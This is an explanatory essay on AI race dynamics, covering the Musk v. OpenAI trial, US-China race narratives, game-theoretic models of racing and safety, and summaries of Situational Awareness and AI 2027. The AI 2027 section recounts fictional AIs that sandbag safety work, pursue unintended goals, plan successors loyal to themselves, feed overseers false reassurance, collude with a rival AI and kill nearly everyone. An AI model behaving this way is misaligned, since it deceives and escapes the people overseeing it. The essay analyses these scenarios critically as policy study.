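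Musk's testimony makes the founding sound like a response to the fear of an uprising. The private emails mention safety, but Google, DeepMind and the danger of one owner come up far more often. Both accounts can be true, since a man who did not mind machines replacing people would be an alarming owner of AGI. But what Musk wrote at the time is better evidence than what he told a jury ten years later. On his third day of testimony, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that human extinction was outside the scope of the case, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

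Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and that Musk's first question at an early dinner about AI had been "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Altman testified that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because no one person should control AGI. He described a "hair-raising moment" when they asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children, Fortune (2026) reported. Altman said Musk wanted control because he did not trust other people with important decisions and had resolved to take part only in ventures he controlled, according to Quartz (2026).

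OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested in cross-examination that Musk's safety concerns grew sharper whenever someone else was in charge (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). But the same suspicion applies to the defendants. Brockman acknowledged that his stake in the company might be worth more than $20 billion, and Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI leaders, including Sutskever, to attack Altman's honesty.

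On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, because he had known of the conduct he complained about more than three years before filing. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. The jurors therefore did not decide whether anyone had betrayed OpenAI's mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved improperly by hiring its employees for a rival business. Musk's lawyers promised an appeal. The judge suggested it would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

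### More labs and a faster race

Musk has since judged the project more harshly than the jury did. He told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, but that OpenAI's founding and Anthropic's later split from it had instead sped up the race, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). This is partly an admission against his own interest, but it is also convenient for him, because he was about to appeal against OpenAI and now runs a competitor.

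Altman proposed in his first email that someone other than Google should build AI first, so OpenAI was in a race from the beginning. The founders were trying to prevent a single winner, and they have done fairly well at that. The technology analyst Evans (2026) wrote in July that the top handful of labs had been overtaking each other every month or two since the start of 2025, and that none had a lasting lead or a clear way to get one. That is close to the balance Brockman described to *Wired*, although it is among a few companies rather than "individual human wills".

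Some of this competition would have happened without OpenAI. Facebook had its own AI lab, and Nadella testified that Microsoft was following DeepMind's work because it wanted similar breakthroughs. Both companies had business reasons to compete, whether or not they feared an AI dictatorship. OpenAI probably sped up the competition by recruiting leading researchers explicitly to build AGI and then raising billions of dollars to do it.

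Anthropic fits well with the pattern of people founding new labs out of fear. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and presented it as a safer alternative. Musk says they left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. Musk is hostile to Altman, so his account may be biased, but Sutskever and Brockman had expressed similar doubts about Altman in 2017. If Musk is right, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over the same kind of distrust that had led to its creation. Anthropic's success spread power over AI among more companies and gave OpenAI another strong competitor to keep up with.

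Musk's founding of xAI, by contrast, looks more like an attempt to control AI than an attempt to keep anyone from controlling it. He founded it as a for-profit company in March 2023, a few months after complaining to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". xAI added another owner but did little to limit that owner's power. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and all of its other co-founders have left, according to Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. If xAI had reached AGI alone, Musk would have been in much the same position that Sutskever and Brockman refused to give him.

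Fear of a single owner helped to produce several labs, which made the race faster. When rivals keep overtaking each other, it is hard for any one owner to dominate, but each lab also has less time to check that its systems will stay under control. Brockman recognized this second danger in January 2018, when he told Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The worry about domination has since moved from Google to AI companies in general. Whether having several labs is better overall depends on which danger is greater.

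Musk's latest proposal, made in July, is that leading labs should get a week or two to examine each other's models before release, because competitors have a strong incentive to find faults. They would also want to learn how the models work, so a lab that fears theft would be reluctant to give them access.

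## The story of an AI race between the United States and China

Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, also brought up China in 2017. He warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. The *New Yorker* reported this, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Altman's warning was an early version of the race narrative, the claim that states or companies are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the winner gains lasting power.

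Two public statements that year made such claims easier to believe. In July, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September, Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the leader in the world". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) quotes his remark as typical of growing talk about an arms race.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, accepted that talk of an AI race reflected real changes in strategy, but they treated the race narrative as a risk separate from an actual race. Either could tempt people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Cave also paired dominance with uprising, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a colleague at Cambridge, has since become the race narrative's most persistent critic.

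The story spread in Washington under President Biden. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the administration imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to the subject of China, and that officials wanted to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". This is better evidence of influence than exists for most of these stories, because what officials said privately matched the reason their policy suggested.

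In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race" and wrote in the first line that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI.

The meaning of winning had changed by then. Several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said victory would mean that the world runs on American technology rather than China's. That is a contest for market share, which has no definite end. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the plan for treating the competition as though it had a single finish line and victor.

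### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that a country that controls it while others don't will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The third is that a nation's security depends heavily on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some other country is already racing, or probably will.

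The story depends most on the assumption that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. AGI could do the work of researchers and engineers, and its owner could run a great many copies at once. Technology would then advance, and the economy grow, much faster in that country than elsewhere, and a large enough economic lead becomes a military one. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might become impossible to close. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use such a lead to make its rule permanent. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in *The free world must prevail* (2024) that "the free world's very survival" was at stake.

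Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race with a payoff table for two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the other does. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs ranked in the same order would give the same result.

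Supporters of racing also argue that it could help make AI safe. Researchers may need to study powerful AI to learn how to make it do what its designers intend, and such systems may help with the research. If so, slowing down would delay progress on safety as well as the danger. A country with a comfortable lead could also use some of that time to work on safety, which a country level with its rival could not do without falling behind.

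The strongest version of the case for an American lead doesn't depend on China racing today. A government can change its plans in a week, but chip factories take years to build, so an American official who saw only a modest chance that China would decide to pursue AGI might still want a lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly dispute the supposed payoffs of racing. They argue that a race would make several catastrophes more likely, including an AI takeover, a war to stop a rival from finishing, and misuse by whoever controls the winning system, and that these would hurt the winner too. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. The Lowy Institute makes a similar point, noting that the United States soon lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. It expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that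 racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible, partly because a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) develops the argument by describing three dangers for a country that races. It might lose. It might provoke a war, for example by convincing a nuclear-armed rival that the rival was about to be disarmed. Or it might win and then lose control of the AI. The first two dangers are familiar from older arms races. The third is new, and it would mean that an effort to keep a rival from seizing AI power had ended with the AI escaping control.

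### Is China trying to get there first?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the United States and China are not racing each other to AGI. He says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strong version of the race narrative comes almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is among American companies.

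China's official plans mostly support him. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the most comprehensive blueprint of China's AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its goal is to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the government to a particular approach. The country's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which transformed every country that adopted them and gave no single owner lasting control. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing do not expect AGI soon.

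Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but their companies have had much less money to do it than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres. The comparison with Zhipu somewhat overstates the gap, since larger Chinese firms spend far more. In February 2025, Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Bank of China has announced investment of 1 trillion yuan, and Beijing has told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests that the government does not treat AI as just another industry.

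Low spending is also ambiguous evidence of what China wants, because American export controls have kept the best chips scarce there. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that putting everything into ever-larger models would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer chips and less capital. The labs might choose differently if they had the chips. Several leading Chinese scientists have a separate reason to doubt that strategy, because they think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

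The size of the gap between American and Chinese models is also weak evidence of whether China aims to be first, because a country can stay close behind without trying to lead, and following is usually cheaper. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a measure from Stanford's AI Index on which the gap shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. American labs attribute part of that closeness to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

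The critics are less independent of one another than their number of papers suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning, the Wire China article and *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a study of how technology companies promoted the race narrative. Another co-author of that study wrote the Transformer article. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote the *Triple Risk* paper, with a third author, and it relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its account of China. But specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings and Stanford describe Chinese policy much as the critics do, and nobody has produced a Chinese equivalent of the commission's call for a Manhattan Project.

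Public evidence suggests that China wants to lead the world in using AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but that its government has not set out to reach AGI before the United States. A secret programme would not appear in that evidence. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public behaviour. Such a programme would be hard to hide completely, though, because it would need an enormous number of scarce chips in one place. Transformer reports no concerted government move to centralise computing power.

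### How a mistaken belief could start a race

In a security dilemma, one side's steps to protect itself make the other side feel threatened and respond in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. If the United States restricts chip exports to keep China from overtaking it, China may see this as an attempt to hold it down and start a crash programme to make its own chips. American officials then conclude from the programme that they were right to worry.

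Changing one number in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table shows how beliefs could decide the outcome. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2.5 rather than 4, because a winner in a hurry may lose control of what it builds. Each country then does better by holding back if the other holds back (3 against 2.5) and by racing if the other races (2 against 0). If American officials think there is a 90 percent chance that China will hold back, restraint is worth 2.7 to them on average and racing 2.45. If false reports lower their estimate to 70 percent, restraint is worth 2.1 and racing 2.35. The United States would then race, and China's best reply would be to race too, which would make the false reports true.

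There are some signs of this. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes American controls and China's escalating response as a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. When the White House released its Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said its first line, about global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

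However, the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and has even let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was racing China for control of the world would be unlikely to allow such sales.

The best-known precedent for a mistaken belief of this kind is the "missile gap" of about 1960. In the late 1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. By September 1961 American intelligence estimated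 that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers.

Kennedy's administration kept building missiles anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The missile gap had never existed, but it helped to justify this build-up, which the Soviet Union then tried to match. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up was only one reason for this. Another was the Soviet leaders' setback in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

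In both cases, some of the alarm came from groups that stood to gain from it. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and AI companies seeking public money and lighter rules have warned about China. But the Soviet Union really was trying to build missiles, and the Americans were wrong about how many it had. Critics of the AI race say Americans are wrong about China's aims, which are harder to establish because satellites can photograph missiles and data centres but can't show what a data centre's programs are for. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so a mistaken belief about it could last longer than the one about Soviet missiles.

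### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams might give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

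Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. The team in second place can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than D below the leader's. If it does, its expected payoff is just under s − D, where s is the leader's safety level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will therefore let the leader win as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it won't be overtaken, which is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

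With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity rises to 0.5, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. The leader wins in both cases. It cuts safety because its rival could do the same and overtake it, even if the rival never does.

This gives some support to both sides of the American debate. Better relations reduce the risk by lowering enmity (e), as critics of racing would hope, and a bigger lead also reduces it, as supporters of export controls would hope. With enmity at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent. But if the measures that double the lead also double the enmity, safety does not change. The teams in the model hold no mistaken beliefs, but under the same formula a leader who wrongly thought that a hostile rival was close behind would cut safety as much as if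 it were true.

The model's most surprising result is that more information can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both, because teams that discover they are nearly level cut safety to win. With five teams that all know one another's capabilities, the risk is 67 percent. By this measure, the arrival of several labs after OpenAI's founding increased the risk.

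Whether public information makes a race more dangerous depends on how the race is decided. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which a team that is slightly behind can still win. Public information then also has a benefit, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads settle the race. This matters for any plan to let the United States and China inspect each other's models.

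In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fear of disaster restrains the team in second place, because overtaking the leader would make a disaster more likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the prospect of catastrophe deters nobody, however large the catastrophe. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player alike, whoever causes it. Each player therefore expects the same harm from moving first as from letting a rival move first, and ignores it when choosing between them.

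Armstrong and colleagues leave out a good deal, and they list some of the omissions themselves. In their model, all teams feel the same enmity, and none would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, although the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed roughly that preference. Only the winning team can cause a disaster. Capabilities are fixed, so the model doesn't cover capture, and no team can steal an AI system, buy more chips or block a rival's supply. The teams cannot sign an agreement, and safety always costs speed. Nobody knows whether enmity between the United States and China is 0.2 or 0.5 on the model's scale. The percentages show whether risk rises or falls, but they are not forecasts.

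### The race as an argument against regulation

Abiri, a professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether deregulation would help them win. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the race.

American companies have for years cited competition with China to argue for the policies they want. In 2018, after Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. A website funded by Marc Andreessen's investment firm warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times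 in its March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the rivalry in support of every policy it requested, including looser copyright rules on training data.

It is less clear how many decisions this language changed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he said he objected because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

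Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, the first of several deregulatory steps listed in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies". But the Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

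Those who use the argument reply that regulation has real drawbacks. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes were already using AI for surveillance and propaganda. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, says that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and give China an opening. Sacks complained that nobody had asked whether China would accept limits similar to those in Biden's order.

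China regulates AI, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out. It has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and Chinese scientists and officials have proposed international cooperation on safety. But some of China's rules exist to censor political speech, so heavy regulation does not necessarily make its AI industry safer.

Abiri replies that leads in AI don't last and that good rules need not slow companies down. He argues convincingly that a country should not trade permanent safeguards for a lead of a few months. But someone who favours racing could cite the same figures, since a country that leads by two percent has little room for delay. Much of the research on how regulation affects innovation is also about environmental rules, and it may be a poor guide to an industry that changes as fast as AI.

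People have also used the same rivalry to argue for more government control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has long cited the danger of Chinese leadership in AI to support stricter limits on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's idea of how to beat China fits its own interests, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false. Transformer is also connected to this debate, because its main funder, Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and paid for some of the research institutes that shaped Biden's export controls.

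### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and was resigning from Anthropic, wrote online that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post spread widely. On 12 September Amodei published a letter proposing that the United States and China agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. He said both should at least promise not to use AI to make biological weapons. Altman and Musk also called for a slower pace, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman told Fortune that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

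Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI wins," and wrote that only China was happy about what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vance was milder. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported him saying that AI carried obvious risks, but that leading companies begging the government to regulate them felt a little like "a Trojan horse".

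Beijing also responded critically. A foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering", and Chinese state media described the proposal as a strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). A professor at the University of Hong Kong told Forlini (2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*) that Amodei was trying to keep a vanishing market lead.

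Each government thought a slowdown would help the other, and each had a point, though about different kinds of slowdown. Beijing objected that a joint slowdown would keep the leading country ahead, while Trump feared that China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone. Amodei had proposed a joint slowdown, so Trump's objection holds only if China would refuse to sign or would sign and cheat. That worry is reasonable because inspectors would struggle to measure the technology. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told an audience to "run as fast as you can".

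The story of an AI race also made it harder for Amodei and Altman to persuade the two governments to trust each other, and both men had helped to spread it. For years they had given the US government reasons not to trust China, arguing that democracies must build powerful AI before authoritarian states do. Amodei's letter repeated his view that the United States should not sell China advanced chips, which made it easy for Beijing to read the rest as containment. This doesn't show that either man was insincere in September. Both had warned about safety before, and people can reasonably become more afraid of AI escaping control as it improves.

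Fear of China gave Trump a public reason to refuse the industry's appeal, although he might have refused anyway, since he had favoured light regulation from his first day back in office. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models* that Trump's response to the appeal included a new agency called AI Force. Congress stayed divided, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told Forlini beforehand that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of advanced models, but that an agreement was a long way off because the two sides had not even settled which models to test or how. Another analyst, George Chen, expected them to explore ways to keep AI from groups that might attack banks or power grids. Neither government would have to slow its AI development to do this, or believe that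 the other had stopped racing.

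## Two scenarios that experts read: Situational Awareness and AI 2027

Two long texts gave people who work on AI policy vivid cases for and against racing to build AGI. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay published in June 2024, urges the United States to build AGI before China does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which the attempt to win the race goes badly wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, had worked at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's draft to make it engaging. Both texts predict that AGI will arrive within a few years and that China will try to steal it, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions about racing.

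### A case for a government project

Aschenbrenner extrapolated from trends in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods. He expected about five tenfold increases by 2027, or a factor of 100,000, and concluded that AGI would arrive at about that time. He argued that a company could then run the equivalent of 100 million AI researchers at 100 times human speed and make a decade of progress in about a year. His argument adds dates and quantities to Good's older one about machines that design better machines.

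If that is right, a thief who took the technology at the right moment would gain enormous military power. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies compare their security with that of "random tech startups" and can barely keep out amateur hackers, let alone Chinese intelligence. He accepts that stealing the weights of GPT-4 hardly matters, since the model will soon be out of date, but stealing the weights of an AGI will. His more urgent worry is that the labs are working out the key techniques for AGI now, so a spy could take them years before there is an AGI to steal.

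His remedy is a government-led project on the model of the Manhattan Project, which he expected to form around 2027 or 2028.

The claim about weak security has the best support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. It reported severe weaknesses in the security of the most advanced AI and noted that American data centres depend on Chinese-made parts. The report shares Aschenbrenner's goal of a lasting advantage over China, so it is not neutral, but many of the people interviewed had seen the problem first-hand. These weaknesses are a reason to improve security, but they don't by themselves show that the government should take over the labs or that the United States should hurry.

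*Against Aschenbrenner* attacks that further step using securitisation theory, which studies how people turn an issue into a matter of national survival and so justify extreme measures. It argues that Aschenbrenner does this with AI, gives up too easily on international cooperation and never properly considers a pause. His failure to consider a pause is more serious because he himself says that the usual way of training models to behave, which relies on people rating their answers, won't work for systems more capable than the raters. A national project that moved as fast as he wants could reach superintelligence before anyone had found a replacement.

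### The plot of AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses each model to help build the next. In mid-2026, China's leader commits fully to AI, starts to nationalise the country's research around a company called DeepCent, and puts a huge data centre beside a nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so it must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

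In the version posted by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, the thieves wait for Agent-2 and steal it in February 2027. They use an insider's login to enter 25 servers and copy about 4 percent of the model's weights from each, slowly enough to avoid a spike in traffic. The operation takes less than two hours. An AI monitor flags a strange transfer and the company alerts the White House, but China already has the weights.

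The government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. New security clearances force out some foreign employees and also some who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they will leak information. British safety testers, who had expected to see new models before release, learn nothing about the models OpenBrain uses internally. These measures, meant to prevent another theft, remove some of the people most likely to notice that an AI is out of control.

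By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing AI research at about 50 times human speed. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for results, and for honesty only where someone could check, so it has developed goals that OpenBrain never intended. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety tasks, as if the model had been underperforming on purpose. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial.

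Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. In response, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings, and the committee votes six to four in each.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which learns what evidence would reassure the committee and supplies it. China's leader, who has begun to fear his own country's AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the president they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI convinces Beijing of the same about America, and each country gives its AI more control. The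 two AIs then arrange a peace treaty that is really a bargain between themselves. In 2030, the successor they designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee limits Agent-4. Staff cut the link through which its copies share thoughts, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut it down and build less capable models that reason in plain English, which people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. To regain it, the president closes the AGI projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. He later rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose". The new models turn out to be safe, and humanity survives.

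### A rival, an AI and a committee

In AI 2027, a rival steals Agent-2, and Agent-4 later escapes its owners' control without leaving its data centre. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a breakout is possible but not the most likely course, because someone would eventually notice, whereas an AI that stays and appears loyal gets to design its successor.

The slowdown ending raises a third fear, as some of the people in charge begin to imagine taking over the world. They could secretly instruct the AIs to serve a small group while pretending to obey everyone else. *AI 2027* supports this with a real 2017 email in which OpenAI's co-founders warned Musk that he could become a dictator. The committee protects itself by requiring joint approval for any change to the AIs' rules and letting every member read the others' conversations with the AIs.

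These rules restrain members from acting against one another, but they don't limit the committee as a whole. It has ten to twenty members, and nobody outside it can overrule the AIs it commands. A footnote compares the committee to C. S. Lewis's "Conditioners", a generation with the power to shape all later ones as it likes. This unchecked power is one good reason to believe Kokotajlo and colleagues when they say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

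In Aschenbrenner's essay, the danger of theft is a reason to hurry, whereas in *AI 2027* theft makes both countries hurry, which lets the AI escape. Fear of DeepCent decides the vote in the race ending, and Agent-5 later uses the same fear to obtain weapons. The warning is coherent, but a fictional scenario can't confirm it, because its writers chose how the characters voted.

### Who read them and what readers did

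Both texts reached influential people. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended Aschenbrenner's essay online in September 2024. Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist, recommends *AI 2027* on its website and adds that "nobody has a crystal ball". In May 2025 Vice President Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*.

Vance's interview is the clearest statement by a senior official, and it suggests that the scenario had little effect on his views. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. In the scenario's race ending, the committee members who doom humanity reason in much the same way. But Vance had already warned against excessive regulation when he spoke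 in Paris two months before *AI 2027* came out, so his position predates the scenario.

The evidence that Aschenbrenner changed policy is mostly timing. Five months after his essay, a commission advised Congress to start a Manhattan Project for AGI. That is consistent with influence, but Altman had already made the Manhattan Project comparison to intelligence officials in 2017, and the commission's job is to examine threats from China.

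Experts also influenced the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues took comments from more than 100 people and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. In a hostile review, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) remarks that the scenario captures fears "more widely shared in the defense intellectual community". If defence specialists already had these fears, they may have liked the story because it agreed with them.

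There is better evidence that an earlier scenario changed a decision, though a small one. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later, and Alexander implies in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it did so because the post was accurate. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" from a much shorter text, a public statement by AI experts (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Her use of the phrase is easier to trace than any influence on her beliefs, and neither would prove that a law would have been different without the statement.

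### Why a detailed story seems likely

The details that make *AI 2027* convincing also make it less likely to come true as written. The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them does. People often judge the combination to be more likely, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy.

In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, although their scenario required an extra event. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

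*AI 2027* includes many such events. Suppose the story needs five: AI automates coding by 2027, China steals a leading model, the next model develops its own goals, the people in charge keep using it despite warnings, and it takes over. If each has a 70 percent chance and none affects the others, every step is likely, but the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

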